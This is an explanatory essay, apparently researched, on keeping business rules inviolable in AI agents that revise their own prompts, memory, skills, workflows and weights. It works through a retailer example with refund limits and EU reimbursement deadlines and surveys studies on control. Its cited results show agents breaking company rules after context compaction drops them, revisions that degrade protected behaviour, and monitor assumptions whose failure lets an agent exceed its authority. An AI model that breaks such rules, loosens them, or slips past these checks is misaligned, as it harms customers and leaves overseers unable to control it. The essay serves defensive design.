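# Specifying Inviolable Invariants for Self-Revising AI Agents in Business Workflows

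## Agents that rewrite their own work, and the rules a business wants to keep

An AI agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as write text. Businesses use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, write marketing copy and pass cases to the right department. Some agents also make self-revisions, which are changes to how they will do the next job. They rewrite their drafts, add notes to their memory, or edit the instructions and code that steer them.

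Businesses allow self-revision because it makes an agent better at its work, but they also have rules that they want to hold whatever the agent revises, such as a legal deadline for repaying customers or a limit on unapproved refunds. Such a rule is a fixed constraint, and anything the agent may change to do its task better is a free parameter.

### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts its plan, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent chooses its own next step.

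Suppose a customer writes to an online clothing retailer that her new coat has a torn lining. The model handling her message can only produce text, so to look up her order it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its inputs, in this case the order number. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the lookup in the order database and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before producing more output. The model then makes another tool call, for a refund of 80 euros, and the harness passes it to the payment system. A final call sends the customer a confirmation.

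*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) places the harness between the model and the environment, meaning the files, databases and browsers in which the agent acts. The harness also stores the agent's memory and determines which tools the model can use and which actions need a person's approval. Liu cites a benchmark in which changing only the harness changed the results. A business that wants to know how its agent behaves therefore has to examine the model and the harness together.

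A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent has finished. If an agent tells a traveller that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The guide also sketches a test for a refund agent that requires a tool call to verify the customer's identity, a refund call for at most about 100 dollars, and a confirmation. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. A program can check the refund amount against the limit, but assessing empathy requires a judge, which can be wrong.

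### What an agent can revise

Researchers usually speak of "self-evolving" agents. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, define one as an agent that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture on the basis of its own experience, with the aim of doing better in future. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent at step $t$ as

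$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the model's weights, $M_t$ for memory and context, $T_t$ for tools and skills, and $W_t$ for the workflow. One round of revision then runs as follows. The agent carries out a task and leaves a trace. Some source of feedback scores the result. An update mechanism turns the trace and the score into a set of candidate changes, a selection step picks one of them or none, and the chosen change produces $A_{t+1}$.

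The selection step uses one quantity to estimate how useful a candidate change is and another to record whether the change has the safety and authorization evidence it needs. Chen and colleagues insist on keeping the two separate because good results show that an update is useful, not that it is safe or authorized. They add that a change can pass the authorization check and still break a requirement that nobody wrote into the check. Both points apply to a business that wants to keep some constraints fixed while letting an agent change other parameters.

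Revising a draft is the mildest form of self-revision. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent asks whether it may fetch the expense policy, reads it, and adjusts its plan. If the agent saves nothing, the change ends with the task and doesn't meet Gao and colleagues' definition, which requires a lasting effect. Draft revision still matters to a business because the customer receives the final draft.

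Changes to context and memory last longer. A retailer's agent might note that a customer prefers exchanges to refunds, and read the note again when she returns in a month. When a long conversation outgrows the available space, the harness may also shorten the agent's history by replacing the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A rule from the older part then stays in context only if the summary repeats it.

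Prompts and skills shape many conversations at once. A prompt is a standing set of instructions. A skill is a package for one kind of job, and it usually contains written instructions, scripts and reference documents, according to *SkillForge* (2026). *SkillForge* describes a customer-support system for cloud computing in which separate agents diagnose failures and rewrite the skills. The designers dropped executable scripts and confined the agents to reading and editing text, partly to make failures easier to trace. In *Teaching Agents to Teach Themselves* (2026), a student project with Microsoft, Kang and Mikolajczyk had an agent attempt support tickets repeatedly and turned its logged runs into skills. Success on the hardest tickets nearly doubled from a baseline of 39 in 120 runs.

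*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text template, which influences the model when the model reads it, from an executable workflow, which determines what runs next. For example, a business may require a manager's approval before any large refund. If that rule is a sentence in a prompt, it depends on the model following it. A branch in a program enforces the rule each time the program reaches it, but an agent with permission to edit the program can remove the branch while simplifying a slow process.

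Finally, a system can revise the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, retrains a customer-service model on that model's own failures. The agent's actions include refunds and compensation. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside model inspects conversations around the clock, a further step separates the model's errors from faults in tools or instructions, and training concentrates on the first wrong decision in each failed conversation. Over five rounds, the rate of failures found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model that Keeta wanted to replace.

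Keeta's business policies change too, sometimes while a version of the model is in service. The team therefore includes the current policy as text in the model's input. It also trains on failures from several policy versions, each judged by the policy in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whichever policy it is given. A person approves each release. *G-CAST* (2026) describes a related system for shopping agents, which retrains the model as its tools and operating procedures change. A company that has kept the previous version of a model can restore it, but removing one bad lesson from the weights is harder than deleting a sentence from a text.

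### Self-revision in business use

Full autonomy is rare in practice. Gao and colleagues call it an aspiration, and Lin, Deng and colleagues would exclude any system in which a person approves each change. Most businesses that use self-revising agents still have a person approve each change, or at least require changes to pass a gate.

The fullest published account is *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a support agent that answers product questions, handles cancellations and routes members to human staff. The system searches for better versions of the agent's prompt, typically once a week. A language model writes the first candidate prompts from the company's business rules, and software runs each one on test cases and scores the results. The system keeps the best candidates, blends pairs of them, makes small random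 changes, and scores the new generation. A winning prompt goes live in stages after regression tests, and LinkedIn can return to the earlier version if something goes wrong. The underlying model and the snapshot of help articles stay fixed during each round.

LinkedIn separates fixed constraints from free parameters by treating its business rules as hard constraints, outside the score that the search optimizes. A candidate that violates a rule is dropped or scores zero. In a two-week trial with live users, the share of product questions that the system resolved without human help rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations it completed rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. The new system also changed how the agent retrieves articles, so these gains can't all be attributed to the prompts.

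There is less evidence about whether the agent followed the fixed rules. Wang and colleagues monitored complaints-related signals such as satisfaction scores and moderation incidents, and none got worse, but they do not report how often the agent broke a business rule or explain how the filter decides that a prompt violates one. The filter also examines prompts, whereas most business rules concern what the agent does, so the model can still exceed a refund limit that its prompt states correctly.

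Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, has a product called Autopilot that reads live conversations, finds where an agent performs badly, and proposes changes to the agent's written operating procedures. According to *Introducing Duet Autopilot* (Jiang, 2026), client companies state their brand voice, policy preferences and off-limits rules beforehand, and can mark procedures that Autopilot must never change. Autopilot tests each proposal against the conversation that exposed the problem and several hundred others. A person then reviews the exact edits and decides whether to accept them. Jiang names the salon-software company GlossGenius and the home-buying company Opendoor as users.

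Human approval is a safeguard, but its strength depends on how closely people read the proposed changes. *DuetBench* (Lin, 2026) reports that teams in the product's trial phase accepted 93% of the proposed sets of changes. *Autopilot in production* (Jiang, 2026) quotes a manager at the lender Perpay who puts the company's own rate at almost 100%. Such high rates could reflect good proposals or tired reviewers. Decagon also found that 85% of accepted changes were still present 30 days later, which it offers as a sign of durability, but this also means that about one in seven was gone within a month. Because approved text can still change in a system like this, a rule stored in that text needs its own protection.

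### A retailer with five rules

We can test every method of protection on the clothing retailer from the torn-coat case. It sells online to customers in the European Union, and one agent handles both service and marketing. The agent can look up orders, pay refunds, issue discount codes, send messages and publish product descriptions. These abilities are not unusual. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), L'Oréal's advisers now obtain a discount code by typing a prompt instead of clicking through about 15 screens. The retailer lets its agent revise its drafts, memory, prompts, skills and workflow code, and occasionally retrains the weights. The retailer wants five rules to hold through all these changes.

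- R1: The agent pays no more than 200 euros in total refunds on an order without a recorded approval.
- R2: When a customer cancels an order under EU consumer law, the retailer reimburses the customer within the 14-day limit.
- R3: Customers who differ only in a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, get the same offer.
- R4: The retailer keeps every promise that the agent makes to a customer.
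- R5: Product claims do not mislead, and they follow the brand's voice.

Because R1 limits the total, checking it requires the refund history as well as the current amount. Two refunds of 150 euros are each under the limit but together break the rule, even if the second comes a week later in a new conversation.

R2 needs more care because the law contains several 14-day periods. The Consumer Rights Directive, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2022), gives a consumer 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. For goods, that period runs from the day the consumer receives them. Article 13(1) sets a separate deadline for the trader, who must reimburse the consumer "without undue delay" and at the latest 14 days after learning of the withdrawal. If the coat arrives on 1 March and the customer cancels by email on 10 March, the retailer must reimburse them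 by 24 March at the latest.

Article 13(3), however, lets the retailer hold the money until the coat comes back or the customer shows that she has sent it, whichever happens first, unless the retailer has offered to collect it. The right of withdrawal does not cover some goods, such as made-to-measure clothes. If a customer ends the contract because the goods never came, Article 18(3) requires repayment without undue delay but sets no number of days. R2 covers only withdrawals, so an agent that sorted every lost parcel under "cancelled order" would apply the wrong deadline. Under the Directive, a contract term that waives these rights does not bind the consumer.

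R1 and R2 can also conflict. If the returned coat cost 350 euros, R2 requires the retailer to repay the full price, while R1 forbids the agent to do so until someone records an approval. If the coat is back in the warehouse but the approver is on holiday, the agent will break one of the rules on 25 March. The retailer can keep both rules only by ensuring that someone approves the refund in time, and that duty falls on its staff, not the agent.

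The remaining rules are less straightforward. R3 compares what two customers received, so no single conversation can show a breach. R4 covers more promises as the agent works. Each time the agent writes that a replacement will arrive by Friday, the retailer has another promise to keep, and keeping it may depend on a courier. R5 uses words such as "mislead", which two careful people can interpret differently.

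Unlike these rules, the free parameters are open to change. The agent may change its wording, the order of its steps, its choice of tools, and the size of discounts within limits the retailer sets. It might find that an apology works better before the refund than after, or that a 10% discount code wins back more customers than free delivery.

The rules and the free parameters often apply to the same sentence in an email. The agent may word a message about a delayed parcel however it likes, but the wording determines whether the message contains a promise under R4. A discount within the permitted range can still breach R3 if another customer received a better one. The retailer therefore cannot separate the rules from the free parameters merely by locking some files and leaving others open. It needs to know whether the agent can revise all the free parameters at will while R1 to R5 hold after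 every revision and in every conversation. A rule that holds in this way is, roughly, an invariant.

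## What it means for a rule to be an invariant

A rule is an invariant if it is true in every state the system can reach. A retailer can't check every state of its agent, because orders, refunds and conversations combine in too many ways, but it can argue by induction. Let $I$ be the rule written as a predicate, which is a test on the state that returns true or false. If $I$ holds in the first state, and every permitted step that starts with $I$ true also ends with $I$ true, then $I$ holds for as long as the agent runs.

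### A running total for R1

R1 limits unapproved refunds to 200 euros per order. To write it as a predicate, the retailer needs two facts about each order: the total $T$ refunded so far, and $A$, which is true if an approval is on record. The rule is then

$$I:\quad T \le 200 \ \text{ or } \ A.$$

A new order has $T = 0$, so $I$ holds at the start. Suppose the agent may pay a refund of $x$ euros only when $T + x \le 200$ or $A$ is true. Every such payment leaves $I$ true, and so does recording an approval. But withdrawing an approval after the agent has refunded 350 euros makes $I$ false, so the permitted steps must exclude that withdrawal. The induction has to cover every kind of step, including those that pay nothing.

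A limit of 200 euros on each refund is a different rule, because it tests $x$ and ignores $T$. It allows two refunds of 150 euros that together break R1. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a compositional authorization failure, in which each action passes its own check but the sequence breaks a rule about the whole.

The argument for R1 also assumed that the payment check reads the true total. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, gives the general method for cases where such assumptions matter. To prove that $I$ is an invariant, one finds a formula $\mathit{Inv}$, possibly stronger than $I$, that meets three conditions:

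$$\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}, \qquad \mathit{Inv} \wedge \mathit{Next} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}', \qquad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow I.$$

A formula $\mathit{Inv}$ is an inductive invariant if $\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}$ and $\mathit{Inv} \land \mathit{Next} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}'$, where $\mathit{Init}$ describes the starting states, $\mathit{Next}$ describes the permitted steps, and the prime marks the value after a step. Lamport says that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive by themselves.

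R1 becomes an example if the agent keeps its own count $C$ of refunds in memory and the payment check reads $C$ instead of $T$. On Monday the agent refunds 150 euros, so $C$ and $T$ are both 150. On Tuesday the harness compacts the agent's history, the summary omits the refund, and $C$ falls to 0. R1 still holds because $T$ is still 150. On Wednesday the customer asks for another 150 euros. The check adds 150 to 0 and allows the payment, which raises $T$ to 300. This permitted step takes the order from a state where $I$ is true to one where it is false.

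The remedy is to add $C = T$ to the invariant and require every step to preserve it. The compaction on Tuesday then fails the test, a day before any incorrect payment. The check and the payment must also form one indivisible step. Otherwise, in two conversations about the same order, the agent could read a count of 0 and pay 150 euros each time.

### Objectives, preferences, averages and assumptions

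Many instructions that a business gives its agent are not invariants and should not become them. "Resolve as many complaints as possible" is an objective. It ranks outcomes, and no outcome breaches it. "Offer an exchange before a refund" is a soft preference, which the agent can set aside when something else matters more. If the retailer turned R1 into a preference by deducting points for each breach, the agent would break it whenever the expected gain exceeded the deduction.

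Chen and colleagues work out what happens when a system selects its own revisions by score. Each candidate revision $\delta$ has a baseline probability $p(\delta)$, an estimated usefulness $\hat u(\delta)$ and a risk $r(\delta)$. The system picks $\delta$ with probability proportional to $p(\delta)\,e^{\beta \hat u(\delta)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that the score counts for more. The expected risk then changes with $\beta$ as follows:

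$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat u).$$

Stronger selection therefore raises the risk when risky candidates tend to score well. This is plausible for a retailer because customers like quick, generous refunds, so a revision that loosens R1 may earn high satisfaction ratings. Chen and colleagues offer the formula as a diagnostic and do not claim to have measured the effect in real systems. They recommend either estimating the association between risk and score or excluding ineligible candidates before ranking the rest, and treating R1 as an invariant requires the exclusion.

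A limit on an average is weaker than an invariant on each order. The average refund in a month can stay below 40 euros even if one customer receives 900, so the limit does not protect any particular order. Such limits are better suited to constrained optimization.

"The courier delivers within two days" is an assumption about the world, and nothing the agent does can make it true. An invariant can still refer to outside facts through the system's records of them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes agents that report security flaws to software maintainers. One of its invariants limits the number of reports, much like the count in R1, and the system refuses any new report that would exceed the limit. Another concerns the identification number that an outside body gives each flaw. The system records the number and rejects any later proposal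 that uses a different one. The retailer could likewise require every delivery date the agent quotes to match the date in the courier's system. The agent can follow that rule even if the parcel arrives late.

### What it takes to show a breach

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows at some finite point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$,

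$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any continuation. R1 is a safety property. Once the agent has paid 300 euros without an approval, no later event changes the fact that it did so.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. For every finite beginning $\alpha$ there is some continuation $\beta$ that satisfies the rule:

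$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"Reimburse the customer eventually" is a liveness property. No finite trace refutes it, because even after a year without payment the money could still arrive tomorrow, so the customer could never prove a breach. Induction alone doesn't prove such a rule. The usual method is to find a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the number of jobs ahead of the refund in a queue, and show that it keeps falling until the refund goes out.

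The 14-day deadline makes R2 a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a parallel case, in which a guarantee of access to a computer resource is a safety property only if it sets a maximum wait. If the customer cancelled on 10 March, the coat is back, and the trace reaches 25 March without a payment, R2 has already been breached.

R1 and R2 are both safety properties, but the agent breaks R1 by paying and R2 by doing nothing while the date changes. Runtime monitors work by stopping actions, so they can't prevent a violation caused by inaction. To make R2 inductive, the retailer has to add an earlier condition, for example that every payable claim has a payment order with the bank by day 11. The proof then depends on an assumption about how fast the bank processes payments.

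Checking R3, the rule about equal offers, requires more than one trace. If a woman with a torn coat receives a 10% discount and a man with the same coat and the same complaint receives 15%, neither trace breaks the rule on its own, but the two together do. Rules about sets of traces are called hyperproperties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced them to express security policies that rules about single traces cannot express.

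When a pair of finite traces is enough to prove any breach, the hyperproperty is a 2-safety property. R3 in this form says that for any two traces $t$ and $t'$,

$$\mathrm{rel}(t) = \mathrm{rel}(t') \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{offer}(t) = \mathrm{offer}(t'),$$

where $\mathrm{rel}$ lists everything that may legitimately affect the offer. Pandey and colleagues use a rule of the same shape for a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its owner is free but not why she is busy. Only a comparison of two calendars, with the same free slots and different private reasons, reveals whether the reasons influence the times it proposes. They warn that specifying the legitimate influences can take substantial human judgment. For R3, someone at the retailer has to decide whether a postcode is relevant to an offer or merely stands in for ethnic origin.

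Randomness complicates R3 further. A language model's output varies from run to run, and the retailer also lets the agent experiment with discounts, so two matching customers can receive different offers by chance. R3 forbids this if read literally. For agents that behave randomly, Pandey and colleagues prefer a rule that the hidden information must not affect the probabilities of the outcomes. If R3 is read this way, one pair of unequal offers does not prove a violation, and even many comparisons give only statistical evidence. The retailer must choose between the two readings before anyone can test R3.

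Restricting the agent's behaviour also affects R3 differently from R1. As Schneider observes, ruling out some executions never breaks a safety property, but it can break a rule about what one value reveals about another. Suppose the agent gives every customer a 10% or 15% discount at random, and the retailer then adds a fraud filter that blocks the 15% offer in certain postcodes. The filter cannot breach R1, but if the postcodes correlate with ethnic origin, it makes the offers depend on ethnic origin.

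R4, the rule about keeping promises, combines several classes of property. "Your replacement will arrive by Friday" creates a safety property with a deadline, and "We will never share your address" creates one without a deadline. "We will look into this" has no date, so it creates a liveness property that the customer can never show to be broken. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so such a mixture is normal. For R4, the state must include a list of open promises.

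R5 would be a safety property if the retailer had a predicate for "misleading", because the rule would then require that the agent never publish a claim the predicate classifies as misleading. There is no agreed predicate yet for misleading claims or for brand voice. R2's duty to repay "without undue delay" has the same problem, and only its 14-day limit is exact.

| Rule | Class | Evidence of a breach |
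|---|---|---|
| R1, refund total | Safety | One trace, up to the payment that takes an unapproved total above 200 euros |
| R2, reimbursement | Safety, because of the 14-day limit | One dated trace, up to the end of the last permitted day |
| R3, equal offers | Hyperproperty | Two traces if read literally, a statistical comparison if offers vary at random |
| R4, promises | Safety or liveness, depending on the promise | One trace for a dated promise or a promise never to do something, none for an undated promise to act |
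| R5, claims and voice | Unsettled until someone supplies a predicate | A judgment that two careful readers may not share |

### From one version to the next

A self-revising agent changes which steps it permits, so a rule must hold across revisions as well as across the steps of one run. Version $n+1$ must keep every rule that version $n$ kept. In Lamport's notation, a revision replaces $\mathit{Next}_n$, which defines the steps that version $n$ permits, with $\mathit{Next}_{n+1}$. The revision must leave the rule, $\mathit{Inv}$, true of the stored records, and every step that the new version permits must preserve $\mathit{Inv}$.

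The new version starts from the state the old one left, including partly refunded orders and open promises, rather than from the original starting state. Suppose the agent rewrites its refund workflow and moves the running total of refunds to a new table that starts empty. The new workflow satisfies R1 on test orders, which have no earlier refunds. But on a live order with 150 euros already refunded, it allows another 150 because the new table doesn't include the earlier refund.

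The October 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues calls the requirement across revisions state-transition safety. Its authors write each change to what the agent stores as

$$(s, \ell, \sigma) \xrightarrow{a,\,c} (s', \ell', \sigma').$$

Here $s$ is the item that carries the information, such as a memory note or a skill, $\sigma$ is the context in which the agent uses it, $a$ is the operation, and $c$ is the condition that authorizes the operation. The item's safety attributes, $\ell$, include its source, the users and tasks it applies to, and the decisions it may influence. The transition preserves the invariant if these attributes remain valid afterwards or the system explicitly downgrades them.

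Suppose a customer writes, "You always refund me in full." The agent stores the sentence as a note, then condenses several such notes into a skill for refunding regular customers in full. The wording has barely changed, but a customer's claim has become an instruction to pay. Chen and colleagues would check the change when the agent saves the skill and again when it uses the skill, because the agent may be allowed to store something without being allowed to act on it.

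State-transition safety and R1 are different requirements. A skill can come from a known source and be properly authorized, yet still contain an arithmetic error that takes refunds past the limit. The retailer needs the attribute check to control what shapes the agent and the induction to show that the resulting steps keep the rule.

Revisions can break protected behavior in practice. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a runtime that replays test cases before it lets an agent keep a proposed change. Of 383 changes it rejected based on these replays, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but made protected behavior worse. A system that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Each round of validation inspected at most two protected cases, so the number of conflicts may be higher. Performance also declined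 as changes accumulated, even though each had passed the tests. Passing a few cases is a much weaker guarantee than the induction step, which covers every state that satisfies the invariant.

Changes to weights are especially hard to check. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), fine-tuning and self-training can alter established safety properties, even on tasks the training examples didn't cover. This need not affect R1 if ordinary code outside the model decides whether a payment may go out, since retraining doesn't change that code. But R5 depends on the model's judgment about wording, so each retraining raises the question of whether the rule still holds.

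An agent may also revise the process that selects its revisions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that any guarantee about the old process must then be checked again. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, makes such checks routine by rerunning the whole test suite at every release. In Soni's runtime, six invariants about the control of actions held unchanged through six further releases while the suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Soni also tests each invariant's checker on deliberately broken models, which it must reject, because a checker that accepts every model gives no evidence that the invariant holds. The core proof covers all 291 reachable states of a small model of the runtime, so its value depends on how closely the model matches the code.

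### Inviolable does not mean unamendable

The retailer wants the agent to be unable to break the rules, but the retailer itself must be able to change them. It may raise the 200-euro limit when prices rise. Legislators may also change the reimbursement period, and an agent that could not accept the new deadline would then enforce the wrong one. *AutoSpec* (2026) treats changing the rules as ordinary maintenance. It starts with safety rules written by experts and refines them using actions that reviewers have marked as safe or unsafe. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) goes further and counts the capacity to take in revised constraints as part of safety.

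Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, show how a limit can be firm for the agent and open to its owner. When a user authorizes an agent, the grant fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of all effects that the agent may ever produce under it. At time $t$ the system may propose any authority $P_t^{\mathrm{prop}}$, but the agent receives only

$$P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B.$$

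The agent can gain more authority below the ceiling through good results, but only a new grant from the user can replace $B$. The retailer could start the agent at 50 euros per order and let good results raise that limit to at most 200.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no revision can carry the agent's effects past the ceiling if four assumptions hold. Every protected effect must pass through a monitor. The monitor's description of an action must cover everything the action does. Helpers to which the agent delegates work must not receive more authority than the agent has. The agent must be unable to alter the monitor. If a tool that issues "goodwill vouchers" also pays out cash and the monitor's description includes only the voucher, the second assumption fails and the proof no longer guarantees that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling.

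Soni lets the system tighten its own policy unattended but requires a person to merge any change that loosens it. This works for R1, since a lower limit can't cause an excessive refund, but not for every rule. If the agent adopts stricter fraud checks that delay lawful refunds beyond day 14, it breaks R2. The retailer therefore also needs a person to approve stricter rules that can delay something it owes.

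Amending the rule can also break the induction. If the retailer raises the limit to 300 euros, every order that met the old rule meets the new one, but if it lowers the limit to 150, an order with 180 euros already refunded violates the new rule as soon as it takes effect, although nobody has done anything wrong. Whoever writes the amendment has to specify how to treat such orders, for instance by applying the lower limit only to orders placed after a certain date.

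### When two fixed rules conflict

Suppose a customer asks the retailer to delete her data, and the agent promises to delete every record of her order by the end of Friday. Suppose also that tax law requires the retailer to keep the invoice for several years, and that the retailer treats this duty as a fixed constraint. On Wednesday the retailer has broken neither rule, because the invoice is in the archive and the promise is not yet due. But it will break the law if it deletes the invoice, and it will break R4 if it still has the invoice when Friday ends.

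Both rules are true on Wednesday, but no permitted step can keep them both true past Friday. Together they are therefore not inductive, and the retailer has to strengthen them, as it did with the refund count, by adding the condition that it can lawfully keep every open promise. Sending the promise is then the step that fails. The agent can still promise to delete anything the law does not require the retailer to retain.

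An unlawful promise may still get through, so the retailer also needs to decide in advance which rule takes priority. It could rewrite R4 to say that the retailer keeps every promise it lawfully can, and promptly tells the customer when it can't keep one. The new R4 is weaker, but the retailer can keep both it and the tax rule. The agent should not decide whether a promise is unlawful, because it could then get out of any promise that proved expensive.

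Stopping the agent does not resolve a conflict either. Schneider notes that monitors used together enforce all their policies at once. Contradictory policies can therefore leave the agent with no permitted action. An agent that does nothing will never exceed the refund limit, but it will miss the 14-day deadline and break every promise that has a due date.

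## What happens to rules kept in text the agent rewrites

The easiest place for the retailer to record its rules is the text that the model reads. It might write R1 into the agent's instructions as "Never refund more than 200 euros on an order without a recorded approval." If the agent can revise those instructions, the rule can fail in three ways. A revision may delete the sentence. The sentence may stay in place while the agent refunds 300 euros without approval, because an angry complaint or a request to raise satisfaction outweighs it. Or a revision may reword it as "Large refunds usually need approval", which allows payments that R1 forbids.

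These causes need different remedies. Putting a deleted sentence back can restore the rule, but repeating one that the agent already reads and disregards may achieve little. Which cause dominates depends largely on what the agent is revising.

### Context: the summary leaves the rule out

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compaction affects agents' compliance with company rules. In each test, the agent received a rule, worked through harmless tasks, and then got a request it could fulfil only by breaking that rule. One rule forbade email to anyone outside the company. A program checked the agent's tool call for violations, in this case by comparing the recipient's address with the permitted domain, so the violation rates do not depend on another model's judgment.

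Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 runs. No model broke a rule while the whole conversation was in context. After a single compaction, the agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of runs. When Chen gave the agents no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so on average a compacted conversation still offered some protection.

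The violations depended on whether the summary repeated the rule. For five of the seven models, a language model judged whether the summary did so. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary included it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Those counts include some runs in which Chen tampered with the text being summarized, but a recheck of 81 compaction runs by three judges found almost the same rates, 0% and 40%. Chen also ruled out conversation length as the cause, at least for GLM-5.1. That model followed the rules throughout an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke them in 60% of runs when Chen supplied a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

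Compaction increased violations most for company-specific rules. Five of the tasks used rules that a model could not guess, such as writing only in English or spending no more than 100 dollars without approval, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four tasks used norms that models already tend to follow because of their training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by 6 points. Violations of the spending limit, the closest match to R1, rose by 43 points. A model that has lost R1 from its context likewise has no other source for the 200-euro figure.

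The position of the rule also mattered. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels and then compacted the conversation. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry, and by 33 when it came in a tool's output. The system message was safe because the harness left it out of compaction. An agent that may rewrite its own system message doesn't have that protection, which is one argument for keeping rules where the agent can't edit them.

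In many harnesses, the same model does the work and writes the summaries. Chen had one model summarize the conversation and another continue from the summary, to find out which job causes the failures. The table shows the share of runs that broke a company rule, with 15 runs for each pair of models.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
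| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from its own summaries. When it continued from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rules in about half of the runs. Chen's conclusion that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure is slightly too strong, since Claude broke the rules much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. But the retailer should still treat a change of summarizer as one that could break R1, even if the customer-facing model stays the same.

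Summarizers probably drop rules because harnesses prompt them for other information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps, which don't include standing rules. In Chen's tests, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23% when the limit was cut from 300 words to 15. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching a rate of 78% after four rounds.

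Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that rules are lost because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. They point to a method that replaces old tool results with placeholders, with which agents solve as many programming tasks as they do with summarizing. But that method never changes the original instructions, so it could not have lost a rule stated there. In Chen's tests, cutting off the oldest part of the conversation led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for summaries by a language model. A method that always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule, led to none. Whether a rule is lost depends on whether it is in the part of the context that the harness discards or rewrites.

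Chen's seven models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and several are smaller, cheaper versions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on hours-long programming jobs. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online, or deriving its version from the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. These figures come from two programming tasks, and an agent won't necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary. For example, it may never have a reason to go online.

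The loss barely showed in the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task performance. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its unfinished program from the disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A retailer that watched only the share of complaints resolved could therefore fail to notice that R1 had disappeared.

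### Putting the rule back after each compaction

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate store, excludes that store from compaction, and reinserts the exact wording into the context after every summary. It also checks that the new context still contains the rules. With pinning, violations returned to 0% for all seven models, because the agents had always obeyed a rule that they could read.

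The pinned text was short, averaging about 47 tokens, and it did not make the agents refuse permitted work. They completed 99% of allowed actions, such as a purchase below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation but not pinned. Pinning also worked when Chen placed the relevant rule among 15 others.

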